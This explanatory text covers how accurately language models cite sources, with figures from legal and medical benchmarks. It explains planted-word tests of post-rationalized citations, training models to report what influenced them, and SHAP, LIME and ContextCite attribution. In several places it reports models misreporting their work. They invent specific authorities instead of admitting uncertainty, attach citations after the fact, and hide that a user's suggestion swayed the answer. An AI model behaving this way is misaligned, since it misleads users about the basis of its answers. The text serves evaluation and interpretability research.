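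Automatic checkers catch many of these errors. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from appellate briefs and added model-written summaries of court rulings. In a test on 390 excerpts, GPT-5 with legal and web search found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8 per cent of the errors, but 76.1 per cent of its flags were correct. GPT-5 caught 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack official page numbers. About half of the excerpts from briefs contained an error, so a larger share of flags would be false in documents with fewer mistakes.

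Between May and August 2026, Virgolin and colleagues tested assistants on questions about EU regulation and compared the references each one listed with an expert's list. A listed article could therefore count as correct without supporting any sentence in the answer. GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval met 95.4 per cent of the criteria for correct answers, and met every criterion on 89.4 per cent of the questions. In a harder mode, the question followed a long conversation, and a simulated user then suggested that the answer might contain hallucinations. GPT-5.5 with web search cited 82.3 per cent of the expected references to the right paragraph in this mode, down from 89.7 per cent. The older assistant with built-in web search improved by 4.8 points, perhaps because its first answers had more mistakes to correct.

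### Error rates in medicine

Current models rarely invent quotations in medical answers, but they often quote too little. In September 2026, *Verifiable by Construction* gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions on four American guidelines about heart disease and diabetes. Each claim needed a verbatim quotation, and a model judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotations. The table shows the percentage of all claims that passed each successive check, for five of the models:

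| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 |

Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37 per cent of its claims, but they supported 97.7 per cent at least in part. When the researchers searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85.1 per cent. The unsupported part of a claim could still be the part that matters to a physician, such as the blood-pressure threshold at which a recommendation applies.

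*Verifiable by Construction* reports that an earlier audit, SourceCheckup, found that at least half of models' medical responses lacked full support. That figure counts whole responses, so it isn't comparable with a rate per claim. If each claim in a ten-claim response independently had a 90 per cent chance of full support, only about 35 per cent of such responses would be fully supported.

### Authorities missing from the answer

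Precision and recall cannot reveal an omitted authority, because they use only the claims and citations in the answer. In the laptop example, deleting claim 4, about keeping a record, raises recall from 0.50 to 0.67, even though the officer loses a correct warning. An answer with only claim 2, citing only Article 33(1), would score 1.00 on both measures without mentioning the low-risk exception.

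Finding omissions requires a separate list of what belongs in the answer. Virgolin and colleagues used a list of six expected provisions for a question about a gas-supply contractor and found that 15 of 16 runs missed at least one. Pharos Labs' assistant, the best overall, left out three, including the articles on the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. A deployed tool has no expert list for a new question, but it can show the passages it retrieved but did not cite. It can also store a checklist for common tasks, which for a data breach would include the duty to keep a record.

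Asking a model to complete the list from memory is a poor substitute. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models some of the authorities cited in a US court opinion and asked them for the rest without letting them search. No model scored above 7 out of 100. When they failed at this or two similar tasks, 20 of the 21 models gave a specific but unreliable authority more than 94 per cent of the time instead of admitting uncertainty. The scoring was strict, and counted a suitable case as wrong if the court had not cited it.

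### Testing faithfulness by planting words

Post-rationalization can survive all of these correctness checks, because the model attaches a source that does support the statement. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a model cites a passage because it used it, adding irrelevant text to another passage should not move the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this by planting words from the model's own answer. In the laptop case, the test would go as follows:

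1. The model states that the company must report the loss to the data protection authority within 72 hours, and cites Article 33(1).
2. Software copies a few words from that sentence, such as "data protection authority within", to the end of Article 34(1), which the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the same question again, using the altered passages.
4. Software checks whether the sentence now cites Article 34(1).

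The planted words add no facts about the deadline, and Article 33(1) is still in the context, so if the citation changes, the wording caused the change.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to cite sources in its answers. They used questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. When the researchers added the words to a random document, the model cited that document in 12 per cent of cases. The figure was 57 per cent for a relevant but uncited document and 55 per cent for one the model had cited for something else. The often-quoted finding that up to 57 per cent of citations are unfaithful comes from the result for relevant but uncited documents.

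These percentages covered only answers in which the copied words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that this filter means little. Even with nothing planted, the words reappeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers, because the model had written them in the first place. They repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and kept every case. They planted each claim's longest run of four consecutive words, measured in characters.

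They also added a control, in which the model answered from the same passages without the planted words. Subtracting the control rate gives the effect of the planting:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted}).$$

The results for Natural Questions show why the control matters:

| Passage that received the words | What counted as a citation | With planted words | Without them | Effect in points |
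|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | For the same claim | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| From a different question | For the same claim | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| Cited for another sentence | Anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |
| Cited for another sentence | For the same claim | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | +13.0 |

For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate must be zero. Removing the four planted words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always chose the most probable next token, so it gave the original answer again. The 14 per cent is therefore the effect of the planted words. The same test gave 9.1 and 14.8 per cent on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9 per cent on a set of web texts.

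The high rates in the third row of the table are an artefact of how the researchers chose passages. They used passages that the model already cited for another sentence, so without any planted words, it cited them somewhere in its answer every time. Planting words lowered that rate to between 79 and 90 per cent across the four datasets, which could still be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the tested claim, the effect was between 10.6 and 19.7 points.

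The control does not explain why the rates for retrieved but uncited passages differed so much between the two studies (57 and 14 per cent). The studies used different models, citation formats, planted text and filtering, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences. Neither rate can be assumed to hold for language models in general or for a current compliance assistant.

### Training on correct answers

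Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On Natural Questions, the citation followed the planted words in 12.8, 14.1 and 14.7 per cent of cases, close to the original model's 14.0. No agent was reliably better than the original model on any dataset. The only statistically significant difference was on the web texts, where R-Search was 3.0 points worse.

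The likely reason is that the reward compared the answer with a reference and ignored the citation, so citing the wrong passage did not lower the agent's reward. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to run their own searches. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to the training as a penalty, but they did not try this.

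### What a moved citation proves

A moved citation shows that a few matching words can determine which source the model cites, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the original source when it wrote the answer. The model could have taken the deadline from Article 33(1) and then chosen the citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan note that a model told to answer from its passages may also be following instructions when it cites the passage with the added words. They did not check by hand how often this applied. They also always added the words at the end of the passage, so a preference for text in that position could have affected the result.

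A citation that stays in place proves even less. A model could answer "72 hours" from its training, then compare the passages by meaning and correctly pick Article 33(1). The planted words would not mislead it, but the citation would still be a post-rationalization. The test can find fragile citations, for example when a company compares two models on its own documents, but passing it does not show that a model used its sources. Removing a passage and running the model again tests more directly whether that passage influenced the answer.

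### Training a model to report what influenced it

A model could learn to report the result of such a removal test itself. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer with a line naming the supplied information it depended on, or "none". To check that line, they removed one piece of information and ran the model four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the answer it pointed to but gave that answer in at most one of the reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not originally given that answer, or if it gave that answer in at least three of the reruns.

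Nine of the 11 frontier models tested disclosed the influence of a user's suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of the cases where it had affected the answer. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 55 per cent, but they also reported being influenced by 65 and 23 per cent, respectively, of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models with a method they call CREDIT. They collected each model's answers, replaced only the final line with the result of the removal test, and trained the model on the corrected text. The table shows the error rates for user suggestions before and after training:

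| Model | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B gave almost no false credits because it nearly always wrote "none". After training, its false-credit rate rose to 14 per cent, but the model improved greatly overall because it named most of the suggestions that mattered. Training the same model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning did not work as well, because the acknowledgement rarely appeared in the final answer that the user reads.

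The gains were smaller for retrieved passages, which are mostly what a compliance tool supplies. On passages with arguments for wrong answers to science questions, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential passages that the model names and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out, so guessing scores 0.50. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75. There was almost no improvement for notes in the system prompt, where a company might put its standing instructions.

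For the laptop question, an accurate final line might be "none" even with Article 33(1) cited above it, because a model that knows the GDPR would answer "72 hours" without the article. An officer could misread "none" as a warning that the answer has no legal basis. The experiments also used only questions with a single short answer, and nobody has yet tested how users act on these statements. For high-stakes work, Zhou and colleagues recommend an external check as well, such as rerunning the model with each piece of information removed in turn.

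## Computing which parts of a prompt mattered with SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME score the parts of an input by removing some of them, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Removing one passage at a time is simpler, but it can miss passages that repeat each other, as the incident policy repeats Article 33(1). SHAP and LIME can remove several passages at once. Researchers designed both for models that return a number, so applying them to written answers requires extra decisions.

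### How the methods explain a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories and gives a probability for each. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to explain single predictions. Suppose a classifier labels an online post as being about atheism. LIME makes copies of the post with random words missing and records the probability of "atheism" for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from the words that remain, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. LIME uses each word's coefficient in this model as the word's score.

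Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a fault in a classifier that its 94 per cent accuracy on posts outside its training data had not revealed. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of which were about atheism.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all describe a prediction as a base value plus an amount for each part of the input. They proved that only one choice of amounts has a certain set of desirable properties, including local accuracy, meaning that the base value and the amounts add up to the model's actual output. These amounts are Shapley values, which SHAP methods estimate. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's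 earnings among its members.

### Obstacles in written answers

A language model is also a kind of classifier, because at each step it gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* treats the most likely next words as separate categories and computes scores for each. But a written answer takes many steps. In an example from mindfulmodeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an eight-token question and a six-token answer give 48 scores, one for each pairing of a question token with an answer token. A 300-token prompt with a 20-token answer would give 6,000, far more than a compliance officer could use.

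To get one score per passage, a developer has to choose a number that represents the whole answer. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) notes that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text. The scores can be calculated from any such number, but their meaning depends on which one the developer chose.

*TextGenSHAP* (2023) points out that long prompts are another obstacle. An exact Shapley calculation needs a result for every subset of the prompt's units, and 20 units have more than a million subsets. Practical methods therefore test only some subsets or merge units into groups.

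Removing words can also leave unnatural text. Without "72", the company's policy would require a report "within hours". Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* that a model's output on such text may not reliably show how it treats normal prompts.

### From prompt to scores

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the prompt into units.
2. Decide what removing a unit means.
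3. Choose a scalarizer, the function that turns the answer into a number.
4. Run the model on versions of the prompt with different units missing.
5. Compute a score for each unit from the results.

For the laptop question, the three passages make good units because the officer can open and read each one. Smaller units locate an influence more precisely, but removing them leaves more broken sentences. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets developers exclude parts of the prompt from scoring, such as template text or the question itself. Excluding the laptop question makes sense, because removing it would leave the model with nothing to answer.

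Software can remove a unit by deleting it, putting a placeholder in its place or replacing it with something similar. Miglani and colleagues, for example, replace the city "Palm Coast" with "Seattle". This keeps the sentence natural, but the score then measures the difference between the two cities. Similarly, deleting the policy clause tests whether the model needed it, while changing the clause's deadline from "72 hours" to "48 hours" tests whether the model copies the policy's figure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried having another language model fill the gaps, but saw no measurable benefit over leaving a blank.

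### Turning the answer into a number

If the model gives access to its token probabilities, the software can keep the original answer fixed and compute how probable it is under each changed prompt. For an original answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ and a changed prompt $x$, the log-probability scalarizer is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

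Some tools sum the tokens' log-probabilities instead of averaging them. This changes the size of the scores but not their order within one answer. If removing a passage halves the probability of a 20-token answer, the sum falls by 0.69 and the average by 0.035, so raw scores from the two kinds of tool are not comparable.

The calculation can also cover just part of an answer. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores a chosen statement by computing the probability of only that statement's tokens, with the earlier part of the answer held fixed. A tool could then score "within 72 hours" separately from "You must report the loss". However, if the answer has already mentioned 72 hours, the model can repeat the figure from there, so the passages may get low scores for the second mention.

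Many commercial models don't provide the necessary probabilities. According to mindfulmodeler, GPT-5 and Claude returned none, while GPT-4 and Gemini returned them only for the most likely tokens. Even a list of likely tokens may not be enough, because removing a passage can make a token from the original answer so improbable that it drops off the list. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assume access to the full vocabulary.

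With text-only access, the software generates a new answer from each changed prompt and compares it with the original. Common scalarizers make this comparison in different ways:

| Scalarizer | What it compares |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF similarity | The words in the two answers, with more weight on rare words |
| Embedding similarity | Two lists of numbers that represent the answers' meanings |
| BERTScore | Tokens with similar meanings in their contexts |
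| BARTScore | How probable a second model finds the original answer when given the new one |
| Entailment score | Whether one answer follows from the other, according to a second model |

SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* similarly uses a text similarity model to approximate the missing probabilities when a model returns only text.

Similarity can be a poor measure for an answer that depends on one figure. If "72 hours" becomes "96 hours" in the assistant's answer and the other 18 words stay the same, a cosine similarity based on plain word counts would still be 0.96 out of 1, although the deadline is a day longer. Rewording the whole answer without changing the deadline would lower the similarity much more.

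A compliance tool could instead use a scalarizer that returns 1 if the answer gives a 72-hour deadline and 0 otherwise. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes a method that would allow this, since the number can come from any processing of the output, such as a sentiment score. However, someone has to write a separate test for each kind of question.

### The formulas

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ units, and let $v(S)$ be the scalarized result when only the units in $S$ are in the prompt. Leave-one-out compares the full prompt with a prompt that lacks one unit:

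$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The Shapley value compares prompts with and without the unit across every subset of the other units:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

If the units are added to an empty context one by one, each addition can change the result. With these weights, a unit's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. The values always add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the results with all units and with none.

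LIME describes each test prompt $j$ by a row of ones and zeros, where $z_{ji}$ is 1 if unit $i$ is present. It chooses a constant $w_0$ and coefficients $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j} \pi_j \Bigl(v_j - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_{ji}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda R(w).$$

Here $v_j$ is the result for prompt $j$, $\pi_j$ is the weight on that prompt, and the coefficients are the scores. The last term is an optional penalty that favours simpler explanations, such as ones with few non-zero coefficients.

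### Three clauses, two of them redundant

In the laptop example, let A be Article 33(1), B the policy clause that restates the deadline, and C Article 34(1). Suppose the probability of the original answer is 0.9 whenever the prompt includes A or B, and 0.2 otherwise. The question always stays in the prompt. This example uses the probability rather than its logarithm to keep the numbers readable.

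Leave-one-out gives 0 for all three passages, because the model can still use either A or B when the other is removed, and C has no effect. The three zeros mean only that no single passage was indispensable, but an officer might conclude from them that the model ignored the context. *MAXSHAPLEY* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) gives the same warning about sources that provide the same evidence.

A model that had learned the deadline in training could also produce three zeros. To tell the two cases apart, the tool has to remove all the passages at once. In this example, the probability then falls to 0.2, so the passages did matter.

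For the Shapley values, there are six orders in which to add the passages:

| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

By these scores, the regulation and the policy contributed equally and Article 34(1) contributed nothing. The scores add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. The officer can't tell from them whether one of the two passages would have been enough, because the Shapley values would also have been 0.35, 0.35 and 0 if both A and B had been needed to reach 0.9. In that case, leave-one-out would have given 0.7 for each, so the officer can use the two methods together to distinguish redundant passages from passages that are needed in combination.

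LIME's result depends on which prompts it tests. A linear fit over all eight subsets, with equal weights and no penalty, also gives coefficients of 0.35, 0.35 and 0. The constant is 0.375, so the model predicts 0.375 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.075 for the full prompt, which is impossible for a probability. Its predictions are off by 0.175 for all eight prompts. The officer would see the same scores, but the poor fit shows that the passages' effects don't add up. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how closely the linear model fits and showing this to the user.

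Kernel SHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee, fixes the sum by changing the weights in LIME's regression. A prompt with $k$ of the $n$ units gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

For three passages, the weight is 1/3 when one or two are present and infinite when all or none are. The infinite weights force the fit to predict exactly 0.9 for the full prompt and 0.2 for the empty context. The coefficients are again 0.35, 0.35 and 0.

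If LIME can remove only one passage at a time, every prompt it tests gives 0.9. A constant of 0.9 and three coefficients of zero fit these results perfectly. The officer could misread these zeros like those from leave-one-out, and this time the measure of fit would not reveal the problem. A measure of fit is therefore useful only if the tool also reports how many passages it removed together.

### Captum and PartitionSHAP

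Captum is an open-source library from Meta for explaining models. For language models, it offers leave-one-out, Shapley sampling, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Shapley sampling adds parts of the prompt, called units, in random orders and averages the change each one causes, instead of testing every subset. Developers choose the units, their replacements and the text to explain. They can also group related units, such as a city and its state, so that the software removes them together.

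Miglani and colleagues demonstrate this with a prompt that asks a model to list the interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. For "golf", the city scored 1.08 and the name "Dave" scored 0.47. For "cooking", the name scored −0.45, meaning it made the word less likely than the replacement names did. Such scores can reveal stereotypes the model learned in training. A similar test could check whether an employee's name affects a compliance tool's answer about a breach.

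Captum's scores depend on the log probability of the chosen text, summed over its tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore found Captum unsuitable for models that return only text.

PartitionSHAP is the SHAP library's default method for text. It arranges the tokens in a hierarchy of groups and divides the credit among the largest groups first, then within each group. According to SHAP's documentation, the results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for grouped players. The hierarchy greatly reduces the number of subsets to test, but it can change the scores.

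Suppose a second company policy also states the 72-hour deadline, and any one of the three texts is enough for the model to give its answer. Each text would have an ordinary Shapley value of about 0.23. If the hierarchy groups the two policies together, Article 33(1) gets 0.35 and each policy gets 0.175. Both results add up to 0.7, and neither is wrong. But an officer who sees the second result might think the regulation had twice the influence of either policy, when the difference comes only from the grouping.

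PartitionSHAP also produces a separate set of scores for each token in the answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues added these up to get one score per piece of input. This is valid because the Shapley values for a sum equal the sum of the separate Shapley values.

### MExGen

MExGen, the framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, deals with long inputs by starting with large units and splitting only the important ones. For the laptop question, it could work as follows:

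1. Score the three passages as whole units.
2. Select the passages with the highest scores, here A and B.
3. Split these into phrases or words, and leave C whole.
4. Score the new mixture of large and small units.

In experiments on summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split at most three sentences into phrases of up to ten words. For questions about a short text, they split only the top sentence into words. This works only if the first round finds the right passages. If that round uses leave-one-out on the laptop prompt, all three scores are zero and no passage stands out for closer study.

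MExGen works with log probabilities or text-only scalarizers, and with several scoring methods. One is L-SHAP, which removes a unit together with small sets of its neighbours. Let $T$ be a set of neighbouring units that are already missing, and let $Z_{|T|}$ be the number of such sets of that size. The score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T} \frac{v(N \setminus T) - v(N \setminus (T \cup \{i\}))}{Z_{|T|}}.$$

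In the experiments, $T$ could contain up to two units, each no more than two places from unit $i$. For the three clauses, the formula gives 1.05, 1.05 and 0. These scores rank the clauses in the same order as the Shapley values but are three times as large, because the formula adds the averages for sets of zero, one and two missing neighbours without dividing by three.

The limit on distance matters in longer prompts. If Article 33(1) and the policy clause are more than two units apart, L-SHAP never removes both in the same test. Removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get a score of zero. Naudot and colleagues describe a sliding-window method with the same weakness, because it computes Shapley values within a small group of adjacent units and always keeps the rest of the prompt. Placing passages on the same subject next to each other would help, but it would also change the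 prompt and perhaps the answer.

C-LIME, another MExGen method, is a version of LIME that uses fewer test prompts and keeps them closer to the original prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used ten test prompts per unit and removed at most two or three units from each. They gave the same total weight to each number of removed units and used no penalty. In their automated tests, C-LIME identified influential text better than PartitionSHAP.

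With a limit of two removals and a constant in the fit, C-LIME would give the three clauses scores of 0.23, 0.23 and −0.12. Article 34(1) (C) gets a negative score even though it never affects the answer, because the only tested prompt with a low probability contains just C, so C is associated with failure in the linear fit. Adding the prompt without any passages returns the scores to 0.35, 0.35 and 0. With so few units, a developer can test all eight subsets.

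### ContextCite

ContextCite also uses a linear model, but for each test it keeps or deletes every unit with equal probability, so on average half of the context is missing. It then computes the probability $p$ of the original answer and converts it to log odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Log odds are easier to predict with a linear model because, unlike probabilities, they aren't limited to values between 0 and 1.

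For the three clauses, an unpenalised fit over all eight subsets gives log-odds scores of 1.79, 1.79 and 0. The prediction for the full prompt converts back to 0.957, which is still higher than the true 0.9 but is a valid probability.

ContextCite uses LASSO regression, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose it because they found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, even in a long context. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 test prompts were enough to score 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

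Thirty-two tests can be too few when a prompt repeats itself. If two clauses state the same deadline, about a quarter of the random prompts lack both, so the tests will almost certainly include some. If ten clauses state it, only one random prompt in 1,024 lacks all ten, and there is a 97 per cent chance that the tests will include none. The probability would then stay at 0.9 in every test, and every clause would score zero. Company policies often repeat the same rule, so a tool should merge duplicates into one unit before scoring.

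### TokenSHAP and joint prompt attribution

TokenSHAP needs only the model's text. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, remove words or longer pieces of the prompt, generate a new answer each time and measure its TF-IDF similarity to the original. The tests always include every prompt with a single unit missing, plus a random sample of other combinations. A unit's score is the average similarity with the unit present minus the average with it absent:

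$$\phi_i = \text{mean}\{v(S) : i \in S\} - \text{mean}\{v(S) : i \notin S\}.$$

TokenSHAP presents this difference in averages as an estimate of the Shapley value, but the two formulas weight the subsets differently. For the laptop prompt, testing all eight subsets of the three clauses would give 0.35, 0.35 and 0 with either formula. The results differ for an answer that has a value of 1 when three passages are all present and 0 otherwise. Each passage then has a Shapley value of one third, so the values add up to 1, while the difference in averages is one quarter for each passage. If TokenSHAP tests only the single removals, it gives zeros for the laptop prompt, as leave-one-out does.

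The last step is to normalise the scores so that users can compare different prompts. Normalising can make one passage look highly influential even if the passages barely affected the answer, so a display should also show how much the answer changed when all the passages were removed.

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPROMPT*, look for a group of words that matter together instead of scoring each one. Their example is the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing "doctor" changes the story little because "patient" implies a doctor, and the reverse is also true. Their method, joint prompt attribution, looks for the $k$ tokens whose combined removal lowers the probability of the original answer $y$ the most:

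$$\max_{T \subseteq N,\ |T| = k} \; \bigl[p(y \mid N) - p(y \mid N \setminus T)\bigr].$$

The number of possible groups is too large to test them all, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Compute gradients once to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token.
2. Remove the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Put one removed token back and remove another in its place, choosing both at random with the help of the estimates.
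4. Keep the swap if it makes the original answer less probable, and repeat.

On the laptop prompt with passages as units, a search for two units should find A and B, because removing them lowers the probability by 0.7 and removing any other pair has no effect. The officer can conclude that the answer depended on at least one of these two passages being present. However, the user has to choose $k$ in advance, and with $k = 1$, removing any one of the three passages has no effect.

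Chang and colleagues criticise Captum for treating tokens independently. The leave-one-out method they compared theirs with does this, but Captum's Shapley sampling also tests prompts with both "doctor" and "patient" removed.

### Gradients and attention

A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when an input number changes slightly. Words are not numbers, so software computes gradients for the numerical representation of each token and combines them into one score. A refinement called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. These methods work without deleting any text, but they require the model's weights, so a company that uses a model through a provider's interface can't run them.

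Attention methods, which also need access to the model's internals, read the weights that a model assigns to earlier tokens as it processes the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a simple version for comparison, which adds up the average attention to a passage's tokens across all parts of the model. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) note in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that attention weights often fail to reflect how the model produced its output. A high attention score for Article 34(1) would therefore not prove that removing it would change the answer.

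### Stand-ins for a closed model

When a provider offers neither weights nor token probabilities, a second model can be used to compute the scores. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) keeps the closed model's answer fixed and uses a smaller open model to compute how that answer's probability changes as parts of the prompt are removed. This avoids repeated calls to the closed model, but the scores measure how the smaller model depends on the prompt. If the large model learned the 72-hour deadline in training and the small one did not, the small model may depend far more on the passages.

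Rezaee and colleagues instead train a stand-in model on many prompts and answers from the target model. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that influenced a chosen sentence in the answer. After training, the method makes no calls to the target model, which keeps running costs low. But it relies on patterns in earlier answers and does not test whether removing a prompt sentence would change the current answer. A compliance team would also have to repeat the training when the provider replaces the target model.

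Some methods with "Shapley" in their names don't remove anything from the prompt of the model that wrote the answer. One is *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to TokenSHAP and can trace a single word, such as the number in a deadline. It compares that word's position in the answer with similar positions in the context, and the closest matches vote on the next word. Shapley values then measure how much each context token contributes to that vote.

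MaxShapley, by Patel and colleagues, splits an answer into key points, has a language model rate how well each source supports each point, and then divides the credit among the sources. This is corroborative attribution, so the scores don't show which sources the answering model used. Someone buying an attribution tool should therefore ask which model it runs, what it removes from the prompt and what quantity it measures.

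## Testing attribution scores before showing them to users

SHAP, LIME and their variants return a score for every clause, even when the scores are mostly noise. Developers can test the scores by removing the top-scored clauses, repeating the calculation, changing its output measure, and adding a clause that determines the answer. Scores that pass these tests can still mislead a compliance officer if the model already learned the law in training.

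### Removing the top-scored clauses

A perturbation curve plots how much the output changes as software removes clauses in order of their scores, starting with the highest. If the scores are accurate, the output changes early. In the three-passage laptop example, the answer has a probability of 0.9 as long as the prompt contains Article 33(1) or the policy clause, and 0.2 without them. The table shows how far the probability has fallen after each removal:

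| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 33(1), policy, Article 34(1) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Article 34(1), Article 33(1), policy | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Mean of all six possible orders | 0 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The average is a simple version of the area under the curve. A ranking that puts the two influential passages on top beats a random order, and one that starts with Article 34(1) does worse. All three orderings give the same result after one removal, so removing only the top clause isn't enough to distinguish them.

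Monteiro Paes and colleagues used perturbation curves to evaluate MExGen on 100 news articles from each of two summarisation datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They measured the area up to the removal of 20 per cent of the text. Higher is better, but only figures in the same row are comparable:

| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
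|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME came first or tied for first in four of the five rows. Leave-one-out, which requires the least computation, beat PartitionSHAP in three. These models are all old and have at most 20 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for a current assistant.

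The removal test also favours methods that resemble it. Measuring the drop in log probability after removing one passage is almost the same calculation as leave-one-out, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They therefore also checked whether the model could still answer correctly with only the top-scored passages. With Qwen3-32B, the passage that TracLLM, a search method described below, ranked highest was enough alone to preserve 86 per cent of the accuracy gain from the full context. Other passages contained the same information, so removing that passage from the full context lost only 25 per cent of the gain, and the removal test alone would have underrated it.

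### Asking people which scores look right

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed highlighted news articles and their summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Participants compared two sets of highlights at a time and chose the one they thought better explained how the model had produced the summary. With C-LIME, 54.5 per cent chose the scores based on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts, and 35.2 per cent chose those based on log probabilities. With L-SHAP, the figures were 60.2 and 34.1 per cent. In the automated tests, however, the scores based on log probabilities were the most robust across different ways of measuring the output.

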